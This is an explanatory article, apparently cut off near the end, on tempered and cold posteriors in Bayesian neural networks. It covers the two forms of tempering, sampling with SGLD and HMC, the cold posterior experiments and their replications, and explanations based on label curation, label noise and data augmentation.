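# Tempered posteriors in Bayesian deep learning and what they mean for AI safety conclusions

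## Posteriors, temperature and the two ways of tempering

A tempered posterior is a probability distribution over a statistical model's parameters that gives the data more or less weight than Bayes' rule does. A number called the temperature sets that weight. Statisticians usually lower the weight to protect against a model that may be wrong, and *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) attributes the method's popularity to this robustness. Deep learning researchers usually raise the weight because neural networks have often predicted better that way. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) named this finding the cold posterior effect.

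A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, written together as θ. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of θ. The Bayesian approach keeps a distribution over all settings. It begins with a prior p(θ), which states how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. For neural networks the prior is usually a Gaussian centred on zero, so that large parameters count as unlikely. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed data D under a network with parameters θ. For a classifier with n labelled examples, that means multiplying together the probabilities the network gives to the n correct labels. The negative logarithm of the likelihood is the total loss L(θ), the same sum of cross-entropy losses that ordinary training tries to make small. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to give the posterior:

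p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant", here the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To predict the label y of a new input x, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. This average is the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so researchers average over a limited number of networks sampled from the posterior. The prediction has two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right parameters, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcomes, such as wrong labels or measurement error, and more data of the same quality does not remove it. If the assumed prior or likelihood does not match the process that produced the data, the model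 is misspecified, and the usual argument that Bayes' rule gives the best predictions no longer holds.

Safety researchers want posteriors to estimate a network's complexity, the influence of its training examples, and its uncertainty. The volume of parameter settings that do nearly as well as the trained network indicates how complex the learned solution is (the local learning coefficient measures this). If a behaviour rises and falls with the loss on a training example across networks sampled from the posterior, that example probably influenced the behaviour (the Bayesian influence function is the negative of this covariance). Disagreement among the sampled networks measures the model's uncertainty. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) notes that many people see Bayesian methods as a route to trustworthy AI, and this measure of uncertainty is much of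 the reason. All three estimates depend on how widely the posterior spreads, which changes with temperature.

### Two places to put the temperature

The vocabulary comes from physics, where a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy U with probability proportional to exp(−U/T). For a neural network, the energy is the total loss minus the log prior, U(θ) = L(θ) − log p(θ). At T = 1 the formula gives the ordinary posterior. Researchers call the distribution cold when T is below 1, which makes it sharper, and warm when T is above 1, which makes it flatter. The inverse temperature β = 1/T is often easier to work with.

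Dividing the whole energy by T raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power β. This is full tempering:

p(D | θ)^β p(θ)^β

Likelihood tempering leaves the prior alone:

p(D | θ)^β p(θ)

Both methods multiply the total loss by β, so each example counts β times and a dataset of n examples has an effective sample size of nβ. With 50,000 images and T = 0.1, the likelihood has the weight of 500,000 images. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, interpret this as observing each label 1/T times instead of once. But repeated copies of an example add no information, so a cold posterior is more certain without any more evidence. When the likelihood is Gaussian, cooling it is also equivalent to assuming less measurement noise, because likelihood tempering then gives exactly the posterior of a model whose noise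 variance is Tσ² instead of σ², as Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) point out in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*.

It is easy to convert between the two forms for a Gaussian prior. A prior with mean zero and variance s² has density proportional to exp(−θ²/2s²), and raising that to the power 1/T gives exp(−θ²/2Ts²), a Gaussian with variance Ts². Full tempering at temperature T is therefore the same as likelihood tempering at T with the prior variance multiplied by T. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) gives this conversion. For example, a fully tempered experiment at T = 0.01 with a prior variance of 1 is also a likelihood-tempered experiment with a prior variance of 0.01, which pulls the weights much more strongly towards zero. Comparing two studies at "the same temperature" therefore requires checking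 which form of tempering each one used. Most other priors allow a similar conversion, but it can fail at warm temperatures if the prior has heavy tails. The density of a Cauchy prior falls off as 1/θ², so at T = 2 the tempered prior falls off as 1/|θ|, which has infinite total mass and cannot be normalised.

Papers use conflicting names for the two kinds of tempering. Aitchison uses "cold" for full tempering and "tempered" for likelihood tempering, and *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) follows him. But *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) uses "tempered" for the full version, and Zhang and Randrianarisoa, who warn against mixing up the two, call likelihood tempering "cold" whenever T is below 1. Wenzel and colleagues write "fully" and "partially" tempered. Statisticians call the likelihood-tempered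 version a power posterior, fractional posterior or α-posterior. The meaning of "temperature" also varies. *Practical calibration of the temperature parameter in Gibbs posteriors* (2020) uses it for a multiplier on the average loss, nβ, which equals n for ordinary Bayes, so a higher "temperature" there means a colder posterior. The reliable way to tell which kind of tempering a paper uses is to check whether the prior has an exponent.

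### Temperature as the price of leaving the prior

Likelihood tempering may look like an arbitrary change to Bayes' rule, but it is also the exact solution of a simple trade-off. Suppose that someone may choose any distribution q over parameters and wants a low expected loss, but has to pay for moving away from the prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(θ) − log p(θ)], measures the distance moved (E_q is the average over q). It is zero when q equals the prior and positive otherwise. With a price of T per unit of divergence, the cost is

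F(q) = E_q[L(θ)] + T · KL(q ‖ p)

Taking T outside and collecting the terms gives

F(q) = T · E_q[ log q(θ) − log( p(θ) exp(−βL(θ)) ) ]

Since exp(−L(θ)) is the likelihood, the expression inside the last logarithm is the likelihood-tempered posterior before normalisation. Call the normalised version p_β and its normalising constant Z. Then

F(q) = T · KL(q ‖ p_β) − T log Z

Only the first term depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when q = p_β, so the tempered posterior is the unique best choice. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (Singh, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) traces the identity to Kullback in 1959 and its general form to Donsker and Varadhan in 1976.

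At T = 1, a change to q that adds one unit of divergence from the prior is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected total loss by more than one. At T = 0.1, it only has to lower the loss by more than 0.1, so the data can move q much further from the prior. At T = 100, it has to lower the loss by more than 100, so q stays much closer to the prior.

By the same algebra, the fully tempered posterior is the distribution q that minimises the expected energy minus T times the entropy of q, which measures its spread. The prior enters the energy as a fixed penalty, and T sets how strongly spread is rewarded. As T falls to zero, full tempering concentrates on the single setting with the highest posterior probability, while likelihood tempering ignores the prior and concentrates on the setting with the highest likelihood.

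The trade-off also explains why likelihood tempering is common in variational inference, which replaces the true posterior with the best member of a simple family, such as independent Gaussians. The standard objective is F(q) with T = 1, and multiplying the divergence term by a factor below 1 is a one-line change to the code. The trade-off can also be justified without Bayes' rule. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error that a randomly drawn predictor will make on new data. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) derives one such bound from the average training error plus 1/λ times the divergence from the prior, where λ is a constant. The distribution that minimises this bound is again a tempered posterior, with λ in the role of nβ, and the argument does not single out T = 1.

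### A worked example

Suppose we want to infer a single number θ, with prior N(0, 1), from n = 100 measurements, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The posterior's precision, the inverse of its variance, is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the measurements. The prior and each measurement contribute 1, so the ordinary posterior has precision 101 and variance 1/101. Likelihood tempering multiplies only the data's contribution by β, which gives a precision of 1 + 100β. Full tempering multiplies the total by β, which gives 101β.

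| Tempering | T | β | Posterior variance | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bayes' rule) | 1 | 1 | 1/101 ≈ 0.0099 | 0.990 ȳ |
| Likelihood | 0.1 | 10 | 1/1001 ≈ 0.0010 | 0.999 ȳ |
| Likelihood | 10 | 0.1 | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | 0.909 ȳ |
| Full | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1/101 ≈ 0.00099 | 0.990 ȳ |
| Full | 10 | 0.1 | 10/101 ≈ 0.099 | 0.990 ȳ |

The conversion rule holds in this example. Likelihood tempering at T = 0.1 with a prior variance of 0.1 gives a precision of 10 + 1000 = 1010, the same as in the fully tempered row.

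Full tempering scales the variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged. Likelihood tempering also moves the mean, towards ȳ when cold and towards the prior when warm. Odgers and colleagues prefer full tempering because they want to correct the variance of an approximate posterior without changing a mean that is already right. For most other explanations of why cold posteriors help, they would advise likelihood tempering.

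In the cold rows, the two forms nearly agree, but only because 100 measurements outweigh the prior. If we add a second parameter that the data do not constrain, likelihood tempering leaves its variance at 1 at every temperature, while full tempering at T = 0.1 cuts it to 0.1. Neural networks have many similar directions in parameter space. Odgers and colleagues cite evidence that the loss is nearly flat in most directions and steep in only a few. The choice of form could therefore matter far more for a network than it does in the table.

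The choice between the two ways of tempering also matters at very warm temperatures. At T = 1000, the effective sample size in the example is 0.1, and likelihood tempering gives a variance of about 0.91, close to the prior variance. Full tempering gives 9.9, about ten times the prior variance.

The β at which a likelihood becomes too warm depends on n. For classical models with a single best parameter value, Ray and colleagues prove that as n grows, the tempered posterior settles into a narrow Gaussian around the maximum-likelihood estimate if nβ grows without limit, even if β itself shrinks to zero. The threshold for the posterior mean is stricter. When β is below about 1/√n, the prior shifts the mean by more than the ordinary sampling error. The warm likelihood row is at this threshold, since its β is 0.1 and 1/√100 = 0.1. If ȳ is near 1, the prior shifts the mean by about 0.09, and the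 standard error of ȳ is 0.1. In neural networks, many different parameter settings compute the same function, so there is no single best value and the threshold is at most a rough guide.

### Sampling from a tempered posterior

For a real network there is no closed form, and researchers need a sampler. The simplest one in wide use is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It is gradient descent with added noise. Each step changes the parameters by

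−(ε/2) ĝ(θ) + √(εT) ξ

where ε is a small step size, ĝ(θ) is an estimate of the gradient of the energy U, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every parameter. The gradient term pulls θ towards low energy and the noise knocks it away again. With small enough steps and a long enough run, the two balance so that the sampler visits each region in proportion to exp(−U(θ)/T), which is the fully tempered posterior. With the noise switched off, what remains is ordinary gradient descent. To sample the likelihood-tempered version, one keeps the noise at its T = 1 level and multiplies the gradient of the loss by β.

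Computing the exact gradient would take a pass through the whole dataset at every step. SGLD instead estimates it from a random minibatch. It sums the gradients over the batch, multiplies the sum by n divided by the batch size, and adds the contribution of the prior. The estimate is right on average, but it adds noise beyond what the formula calls for. Finite step sizes add further error. The sampler's actual temperature may therefore differ from the one the researcher set.

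Wenzel and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with a target of T = 1, using a related sampler that also uses momentum. They estimated the actual temperature from the sampled parameters and their gradients. Without corrections, the sampler ran at about 1.7. It ran at about 0.94 with two corrections, one that rescales the noise layer by layer and one that shrinks the step size in cycles. Test accuracy was a poor guide to the temperature error. With only the first correction, the sampler ran at 1.23 but still reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 88.2% with both. They also found an earlier paper whose posterior was cold only because of an implementation mistake.

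### Other things called temperature

Three other settings share the name, and none of them produces a tempered posterior over parameters.

Softmax temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's confidence after training without changing its parameters. It divides the network's raw class scores, called logits, by T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities sharper or flatter. Likelihood tempering uses similar arithmetic but does not renormalise. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and T = 0.5. Temperature scaling squares them and renormalises, giving about 0.94 and 0.06. Likelihood tempering only squares them, and uses the results, 0.64 and 0.04, as weights on θ. Because these weights do not add up to one, Wenzel and colleagues argued that a tempered softmax likelihood is in general not a valid likelihood. Kapoor and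 colleagues answer that it is valid as a count of repeated labels.

A chatbot's temperature setting controls how varied the text is by acting on the same logits, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The term "posterior tempering" can mislead here, because *BCT* (2026), a paper on language models that generate text by removing noise, uses it for dividing logits by T. That posterior is a distribution over which token belongs at a position, given the noisy input, and the network's parameters do not change.

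The last is the temperature ladder, which helps samplers that get stuck. A posterior may have several separate peaks, and a sampler on one of them may never find the others. Flattening the distribution lowers the barriers between peaks. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) starts from an infinite temperature, where the data have no effect, and cools in stages to T = 1, so the final target is the ordinary posterior. The researcher uses the warmer distributions only to reach that target and draws no conclusions from them. With a tempered posterior, the researcher uses the samples taken at T ≠ 1 to make predictions or to measure complexity and influence.

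## Experiments that found cold posteriors predict better

Researchers used cold posteriors for years before anyone studied them closely. Wenzel and colleagues searched the earlier literature and found four papers that had sampled deep networks at temperatures of 1/5 or lower. Two had done so by accident. The implementation mistake mentioned earlier set T to 1/√n in one, and the original code for the other ran at about T = 0.0045. The team behind the second paper later added a study of tempering. A third team had counted every image five times to allow for data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each example. Four more papers, on variational inference, had reduced the penalty for moving away from the prior, in one case to as little as 0.00001 of its Bayesian value. Wenzel's team knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

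### The founding experiments

Their own experiments used two networks. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, to sort the 50,000 small training photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They trained the other, a CNN-LSTM with both convolutional and recurrent layers, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Every parameter had a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and they used full tempering.

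The sampler was related to SGLD but used momentum, so each step kept part of the previous step's motion before adding the new gradient and noise. On CIFAR-10 it ran for 1,500 epochs (passes through the training data). The step size shrank over each 50-epoch cycle, and the team saved one network at the end of the cycle, when the simulation was most accurate. They then averaged the predictions of the resulting 27 networks.

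At T = 1, the average of these networks classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, while a single network trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached 92.2%. With cooling, the average outperformed the SGD network. Its accuracy and cross-entropy both improved clearly once T fell below 1/10, and the gain persisted down to T = 0.0001, where the likelihood counts as much as it would with 500 million images. On IMDB, accuracy was 82.0% at T = 1, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

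The comparison with SGD slightly favours the cold posterior. At T = 0.0001 the sampler is very close to an optimiser, so the result is nearly an average of 27 optimised networks, and averaging usually helps. The comparison between temperatures does not have this problem, because the result at each temperature averages the same number of networks.

Wenzel and colleagues also trained plain fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth at a width of 128 units and the width at a depth of three layers. The best temperature fell as the networks got deeper or wider. The effect of the amount of training data was less consistent. With few images, cross-entropy worsened much less for the T = 1 posterior than for SGD, but with few reviews the posterior deteriorated faster than SGD.

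### Whether a poor sampler could produce the effect

If a sampler spreads its networks more widely than the true posterior does, lowering the temperature may help only because it cancels that error. The team ran most of its checks to try to rule this out.

One check estimated the sampler's temperature from the momenta of each group of parameters. In a correct simulation the momenta follow a known Gaussian distribution, so 99% of these estimates should fall inside a known range. With both of the sampler's corrections switched on, 98.9% did so for the ResNet and 95.4% for the CNN-LSTM. However, a temperature estimate close to the target is weak evidence that a sampler works. Without the layer-by-layer correction, the IMDB sampler's accuracy fell to 51.3%, barely better than guessing, but the separate estimate based on parameters and gradients still gave a temperature of 1.01.

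The team also built a problem where T = 1 had to be best. They drew a small network at random from the prior and used it to label 100 training points and 10,000 test points. Since these data come from the assumed prior and likelihood, Bayes' rule gives the best predictions on average, and any cold posterior effect would have to come from the sampler. They compared their sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle moving over the energy surface and then accepts or rejects each move to correct the simulation's errors. Both methods predicted best at T = 1. This is good evidence that the sampler does not always create a cold posterior effect, but the test was easy because the networks had ten units per layer and the sampler used all the data at every step, which avoided minibatch noise.

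To test the effect of minibatch noise, the team repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with batches of 32 to 256 images. A temperature below 1 was best at every batch size. They also estimated that with infinitely many sampled networks, the cross-entropy at T = 1 would improve to 0.341, which is still worse than the cold posteriors achieved.

That left the likelihood as a possible explanation. The CIFAR-10 experiment used data augmentation and batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the whole minibatch and so makes the prediction for one image depend on others. Neither technique fits neatly into a likelihood. Without them, the best accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.0193, compared with 87.1% at T = 1, and cross-entropy was almost identical at the two temperatures. The team called this result "slightly inconclusive" and relied instead on the IMDB experiment, which had used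 neither technique and still showed a clear effect.

### The test with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the doubt about sampling by running HMC on the same kinds of network at full size, computing every gradient over the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, a single sample took 70,248 steps and about an hour on 512 of Google's AI chips. The full run of three chains used as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. They wanted to show what the exact posterior predicts so that faster methods could be judged against it, and did not propose HMC at this scale as a practical method.

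HMC can miss important regions of the posterior, but a standard diagnostic that compares variation between and within chains showed good agreement for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. The chains agreed poorly on some individual weights, which matters less for prediction because different weights can compute the same function.

On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, HMC samples from the T = 1 posterior reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a single SGD network and 88.5% for an average of 50 separately trained networks. This contradicts the founding study's finding that the T = 1 posterior predicts worse than SGD.

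For the full-size networks, the team varied the temperature of the HMC posterior only on IMDB. They tried T = 10, 3, 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03, and T = 1 gave both the best accuracy and the best likelihood on test reviews. The founding study had found the best results in a range that includes 0.1 and 0.03. But each temperature had a single chain of 40 samples, and neighbouring temperatures differed by a factor of about three. The sweep is therefore only weak evidence against a small gain from cooling, for example at T = 0.6, though it is strong evidence against a large one.

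### Where the two studies differ

Both teams used full tempering, so the disagreement does not come from the two definitions of temperature. Almost everything else changed.

| | Wenzel and colleagues | Izmailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | Minibatch sampler with momentum | HMC |
| Data used for each gradient | 128 images or 32 reviews | The whole training set |
| Accept-or-reject step | No | Yes |
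| Prior variance | 1 | 1/5 on CIFAR-10, about 1/40 on IMDB |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 50,000, with augmentation | 40,960, without augmentation |
| Normalisation in ResNet-20 | Across the minibatch | Within each image |
| Main temperature comparison | CIFAR-10 and IMDB | IMDB |
| T = 1 against one SGD network | Worse | Better |

Data augmentation is the main suspected cause of the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues ran the original study's code at T = 1 and T = 0.1, with and without augmentation and with either type of normalisation. With augmentation and batch normalisation, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1%. Without augmentation, it lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 85.2%. Changing the normalisation did not alter this pattern. They concluded that the effect was largely an artefact of augmentation.

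This cannot explain IMDB, where neither team augmented the data. The remaining candidates are the sampler and the prior.

Izmailov's team found direct evidence against the original IMDB sampling run. They ran the published code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, about three and a half points above the original figure. They also pointed out that the original study itself got good results at T = 1 with large batches. Minibatch noise and the lack of an accept-or-reject step should both make the sampled networks too spread out, and cooling would then bring them closer to the real posterior. The same sampler was also the least accurate of the four minibatch samplers they compared at T = 1 on unaugmented CIFAR-10, with 87.5% accuracy against 89.3% to 89.6% for the others.

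Some of the gain from cooling may also have come from a tighter prior, because full tempering scales the prior variance by T. The temperatures that worked best on IMDB in the founding study correspond to prior variances of 0.01 to 0.2, and Izmailov's team chose a value in that range, 1/40 (0.025), by tuning. Two results suggest that the prior wasn't the main reason. HMC performed well over a wide range of prior variances, and the founding study found a cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 at every prior variance it tried. The sampler looks like the better explanation, but neither team ran the experiment that would settle it, an HMC temperature sweep on IMDB with a prior variance of 1.

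### Attempts to replicate the results

In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) also used IMDB, comparing several approximations to the same posterior for a CNN-LSTM with 2.7 million parameters, over five random seeds. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the best parameter setting, showed a strong cold posterior effect, while minibatch sampling showed a very mild one. They concluded that the effect comes more from crude approximation than from Bayesian learning itself.

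Odgers and colleagues show that when the exact posterior is Gaussian, a variational approximation with independent parameters can predict with too much variance, and a suitable cold temperature restores the exact posterior's predictions. A gain from cooling in variational inference therefore does not necessarily mean that the exact posterior predicts badly. However, the IMDB replication used the same prior variance of 1/40 as the HMC study, so it cannot separate the effect of the sampler from that of the prior.

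*Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* reports the most careful replication on CIFAR-10. The team used the original study's sampler but tuned it to pass the temperature diagnostics rather than to predict well. They tried nine values of β from 0.1 to 1,000, chose the best on a separate validation set, and repeated each run five times. Cooling raised accuracy from 88.4% to 92.8% with data augmentation and from 89.1% to 89.9% without it.

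| CIFAR-10 experiment | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy when cold | Cold temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izmailov and colleagues, batch normalisation | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.1 |
| Izmailov and colleagues, per-image normalisation | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.1 |
| *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* | Yes | 88.4% | 92.8% | Best of nine |
| Wenzel and colleagues, per-image normalisation | No | 87.1% | 87.8% | 0.0193 |
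| Izmailov and colleagues, batch normalisation | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.1 |
| Izmailov and colleagues, per-image normalisation | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.1 |
| *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* | No | 89.1% | 89.9% | Best of nine |

The result with augmentation is solid. Three teams found it, and the gain is about four percentage points where there are figures for both temperatures. Without augmentation, the results disagree on whether cooling helps or hurts. The two gains are both below one point. The founding study's figure is the best of several temperatures judged on the test set, which tends to inflate it. The later replication's 0.8-point gain avoids that problem but is only about twice its standard error. The losses come from a single cold temperature, so they do not rule out a small gain at another. All of these runs used minibatch samplers, and an HMC temperature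 sweep on CIFAR-10 would be a much better test.

The same replication also tested easier problems. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the best temperature raised accuracy only from 99.28% to 99.32%. On small regression datasets, cooling cut the squared error by about a third for the energy use of buildings and by 40% for naval propulsion, but it did not help predict the strength of concrete. These datasets had no augmentation, so augmentation cannot be the only cause of cold posterior effects.

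There is little evidence from larger networks. Duffield and colleagues applied minibatch sampling to Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, but they sampled only its last attention layer (218 million parameters) and did not report results at different temperatures. None of the temperature comparisons above used a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The founding study's capacity experiment suggests that larger networks might predict best with colder posteriors, but it used fully connected image classifiers, and extrapolating from those to a language model would be a mistake.

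### Cold posteriors in reinforcement learning

The clearest recent case for cooling comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the total future reward from each possible action. Their Bayesian version explores by drawing a network from a posterior, acting on its estimates for a while and then drawing another. If the posterior is too narrow, the agent may never try the best action, so cooling, which narrows the posterior, should be risky.

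Colder posteriors still earned more reward on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, where the team tested T = 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with 50 random seeds. The team had tuned the learning rate, prior and likelihood at T = 1 on one of the games, Breakout, which should have favoured the ordinary posterior, but cooling improved the results even there. On Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration, T = 0 also solved the problem more often than T = 1. The experiments used no data augmentation.

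This does not quite replicate the cold posterior effect, which concerns predictions on held-out data, whereas reward also depends on how the agent explores and what data it collects as a result. The team also ran ten chains in parallel, so even with no sampling noise the T = 0 agent could switch between ten optimised networks. The result shows that this ensemble beat the sampled posterior, but it is weaker evidence about whether uncertainty itself is harmful.

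The gap between temperatures also depended on the model's assumptions. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior, which allows more large weights, raised reward at T = 1. A prior fitted to networks trained on other tasks almost closed the gap in three of the four games. When van der Vaart and colleagues also fitted the likelihood to each game's prediction errors, T = 1 beat T = 0 in every game except Asterix, where the agent learned nothing. But agents at both temperatures then earned much less reward than with the fitted prior alone.

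Warm posteriors can also perform best. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) reports a temperature experiment on a Bayesian generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce samples resembling its training data. The experiment used full tempering and four Gaussian priors, with widths from 0.3 to 10. The generated distribution came closest to the true one at a cold temperature when the prior was narrow and at a warm temperature when it was wide.

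## Proposed causes of the cold posterior effect

If cooling reliably improves predictions, then the likelihood, the prior over the weights or the approximation to the posterior is wrong. Researchers have proposed each of these as the cause. Those who blame the likelihood argue either that benchmark labels are less noisy than the likelihood implies or that data augmentation distorts it.

### Curated labels

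Aitchison's explanation starts with how the image benchmarks were built. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told that "It's worse to include one that shouldn't be included than to exclude one", and the dataset's creator, Alex Krizhevsky, then checked every label. ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, included an image only if several online workers agreed on what it showed. These procedures removed most ambiguous images, but the usual likelihood models each remaining label as if one person had labelled an unfiltered image.

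In Aitchison's simplified model, S people label every image independently and pick a label at random if the image is ambiguous. The dataset keeps the image only if all S agree. If p(y | x, θ) is the probability that one labeller gives image x the label y, the probability that all of them do is

p(y | x, θ) × … × p(y | x, θ) = p(y | x, θ)^S

When S labellers independently agree on a label, the likelihood for a single label is raised to the power S, which is likelihood tempering with β = S, or T = 1/S. If one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, a single label favours the first by a factor of 1.5, while agreement among seven labellers favours it by 1.5⁷, or about 17.

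Aitchison shows that these probabilities should not be rescaled to add up to one, even though every image in the dataset has a consensus label. Whether an image is kept in the dataset also depends on θ, so its inclusion is evidence that it lies far from any boundary between classes. The joint probability of a kept image and its label is proportional to p(y | x, θ)^S.

The complete likelihood also has a term for each rejected image, 1 − Σ p(y | x, θ)^S, where the sum runs over the classes. Nobody kept the rejected images, so researchers leave this term out. The best temperature should therefore be only roughly 1/S. This matches Aitchison's simulations, where the best temperature fell as he added labellers but did not follow 1/S exactly.

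He tested the theory on real data in three ways, most directly with Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. He compared 12,500 galaxies chosen at random with the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most, and trained on 2,500 from each group. As the temperature fell, test error and log-likelihood changed by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies, but by only about 20% on the random ones.

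In another test, Aitchison restored the missing labels. He trained on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, which have about 50 human labels each in the CIFAR-10H dataset, and tested on the usual training set. Cooling helped a lot when he used one label per image and far less when he used all 50. However, almost any explanation would predict this, because the annotators were unanimous on nearly half the images, and 50 identical labels have the same effect as setting T = 0.02. Aitchison acknowledges that the result is unsurprising and replies that a Bayesian should use all the labels that exist. That is true, but it does not show that missing labels were the reason cooling helped.

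He also replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. The cold posterior effect shrank and eventually reversed as he added noise. He thinks this counts against a bad prior as the cause, because noisy labels should not change the prior's faults. But the result equally supports a broader explanation in which the likelihood overestimates label noise, whether or not the data were curated.

The main difficulty for the theory is that curated datasets do not always show the effect. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues ran a minibatch sampler without augmentation on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a curated set of house-number photographs. T = 1 was close to optimal on both, but cooling should have helped if curation were enough to cause the effect. Curation may still strengthen an effect caused by something else, such as augmentation. The Galaxy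 Zoo experiment could not separate the two because it used randomly rotated images in both groups.

### Overestimated label noise

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that cooling can compensate when a model overestimates aleatoric uncertainty. On datasets such as CIFAR-10, two people would almost always give an image the same label, so a model overestimates aleatoric uncertainty if it assigns too high a probability to disagreement.

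They demonstrated this with Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For regression, the posterior has an exact formula, so sampling errors cannot affect the result. They generated 100 data points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted them three times, each time with the correct prior but a different assumption about the noise.

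| Assumed noise | True noise | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Below 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Above 1 |

A wrong noise level can therefore produce a cold posterior effect by itself. The comparison with neural networks is inexact, though, because Adlam and colleagues multiplied the whole predictive variance by T, including the measurement noise. Studies of neural networks temper only the distribution over parameters.

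For classification, Adlam and colleagues used the Gaussian process that a network with two hidden layers approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. They trained it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and temperatures below 1 improved both accuracy and log-likelihood. They also calculated that, in a simple two-class model, two labels of the same input would differ 2% of the time at T = 1 and about 0.4% of the time at T = 0.01.

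Kapoor and colleagues explain why the standard classification likelihood might imply so much noise. Suppose there are C classes and every set of class probabilities is equally plausible before the label is seen. This is equivalent to starting with one imaginary observation of each class. One real label adds one observation, so the expected probability of the labelled class is 2/(C + 1), or about 2% with 100 classes.

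Two changes can raise the expected probability of the observed label. Likelihood tempering counts the label β = 1/T times, which gives (1 + β)/(C + β), or 50.5% for C = 100 classes at T = 0.01. The other change is to start with fewer imaginary observations. With α of them per class, the expected probability is (1 + α)/(1 + Cα), which is also 50.5% when α = 0.01. Kapoor and colleagues call this second approach the noisy Dirichlet model, after the Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. Both calculations treat each image separately, but a network's weights tie its predictions together, so a real network's confidence may be very different.

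They tested the idea with a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. With the standard likelihood, T = 0.001 gave the best accuracy. With the noisy Dirichlet model at α = 0.000001, accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature and close to its best at T = 1. When they added label noise to CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the best T and the best α both depended on the amount of noise.

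This experiment shows that a network with high confidence in its training labels no longer needs cooling. It is weaker evidence that the noisy Dirichlet model is correct, because researchers have to tune α just as they would tune T, and a value of 0.000001 amounts to near certainty about the labels. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) also found that Kapoor's team described its method as a change to the prior but sampled from a Gaussian approximation that changes the likelihood too. When the paper tested the two changes separately, neither matched a cold posterior.

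### Data augmentation

Izmailov's team had found that cooling helped on CIFAR-10 with augmentation and hurt without it. Kapoor and colleagues derive a reason from the way samplers use augmented images. Suppose that each image x has K possible versions t₁(x), …, t_K(x), such as crops and reflections. At each step the sampler picks one version at random, so on average the image contributes

(1/K) Σ log p(y | tⱼ(x), θ)

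to the log-likelihood, where the sum runs over all K versions. Each version counts as 1/K of an example. Compared with a dataset that contains every version as a full example, this is a warm posterior with T = K, and cooling the likelihood to T = 1/K would cancel the difference.

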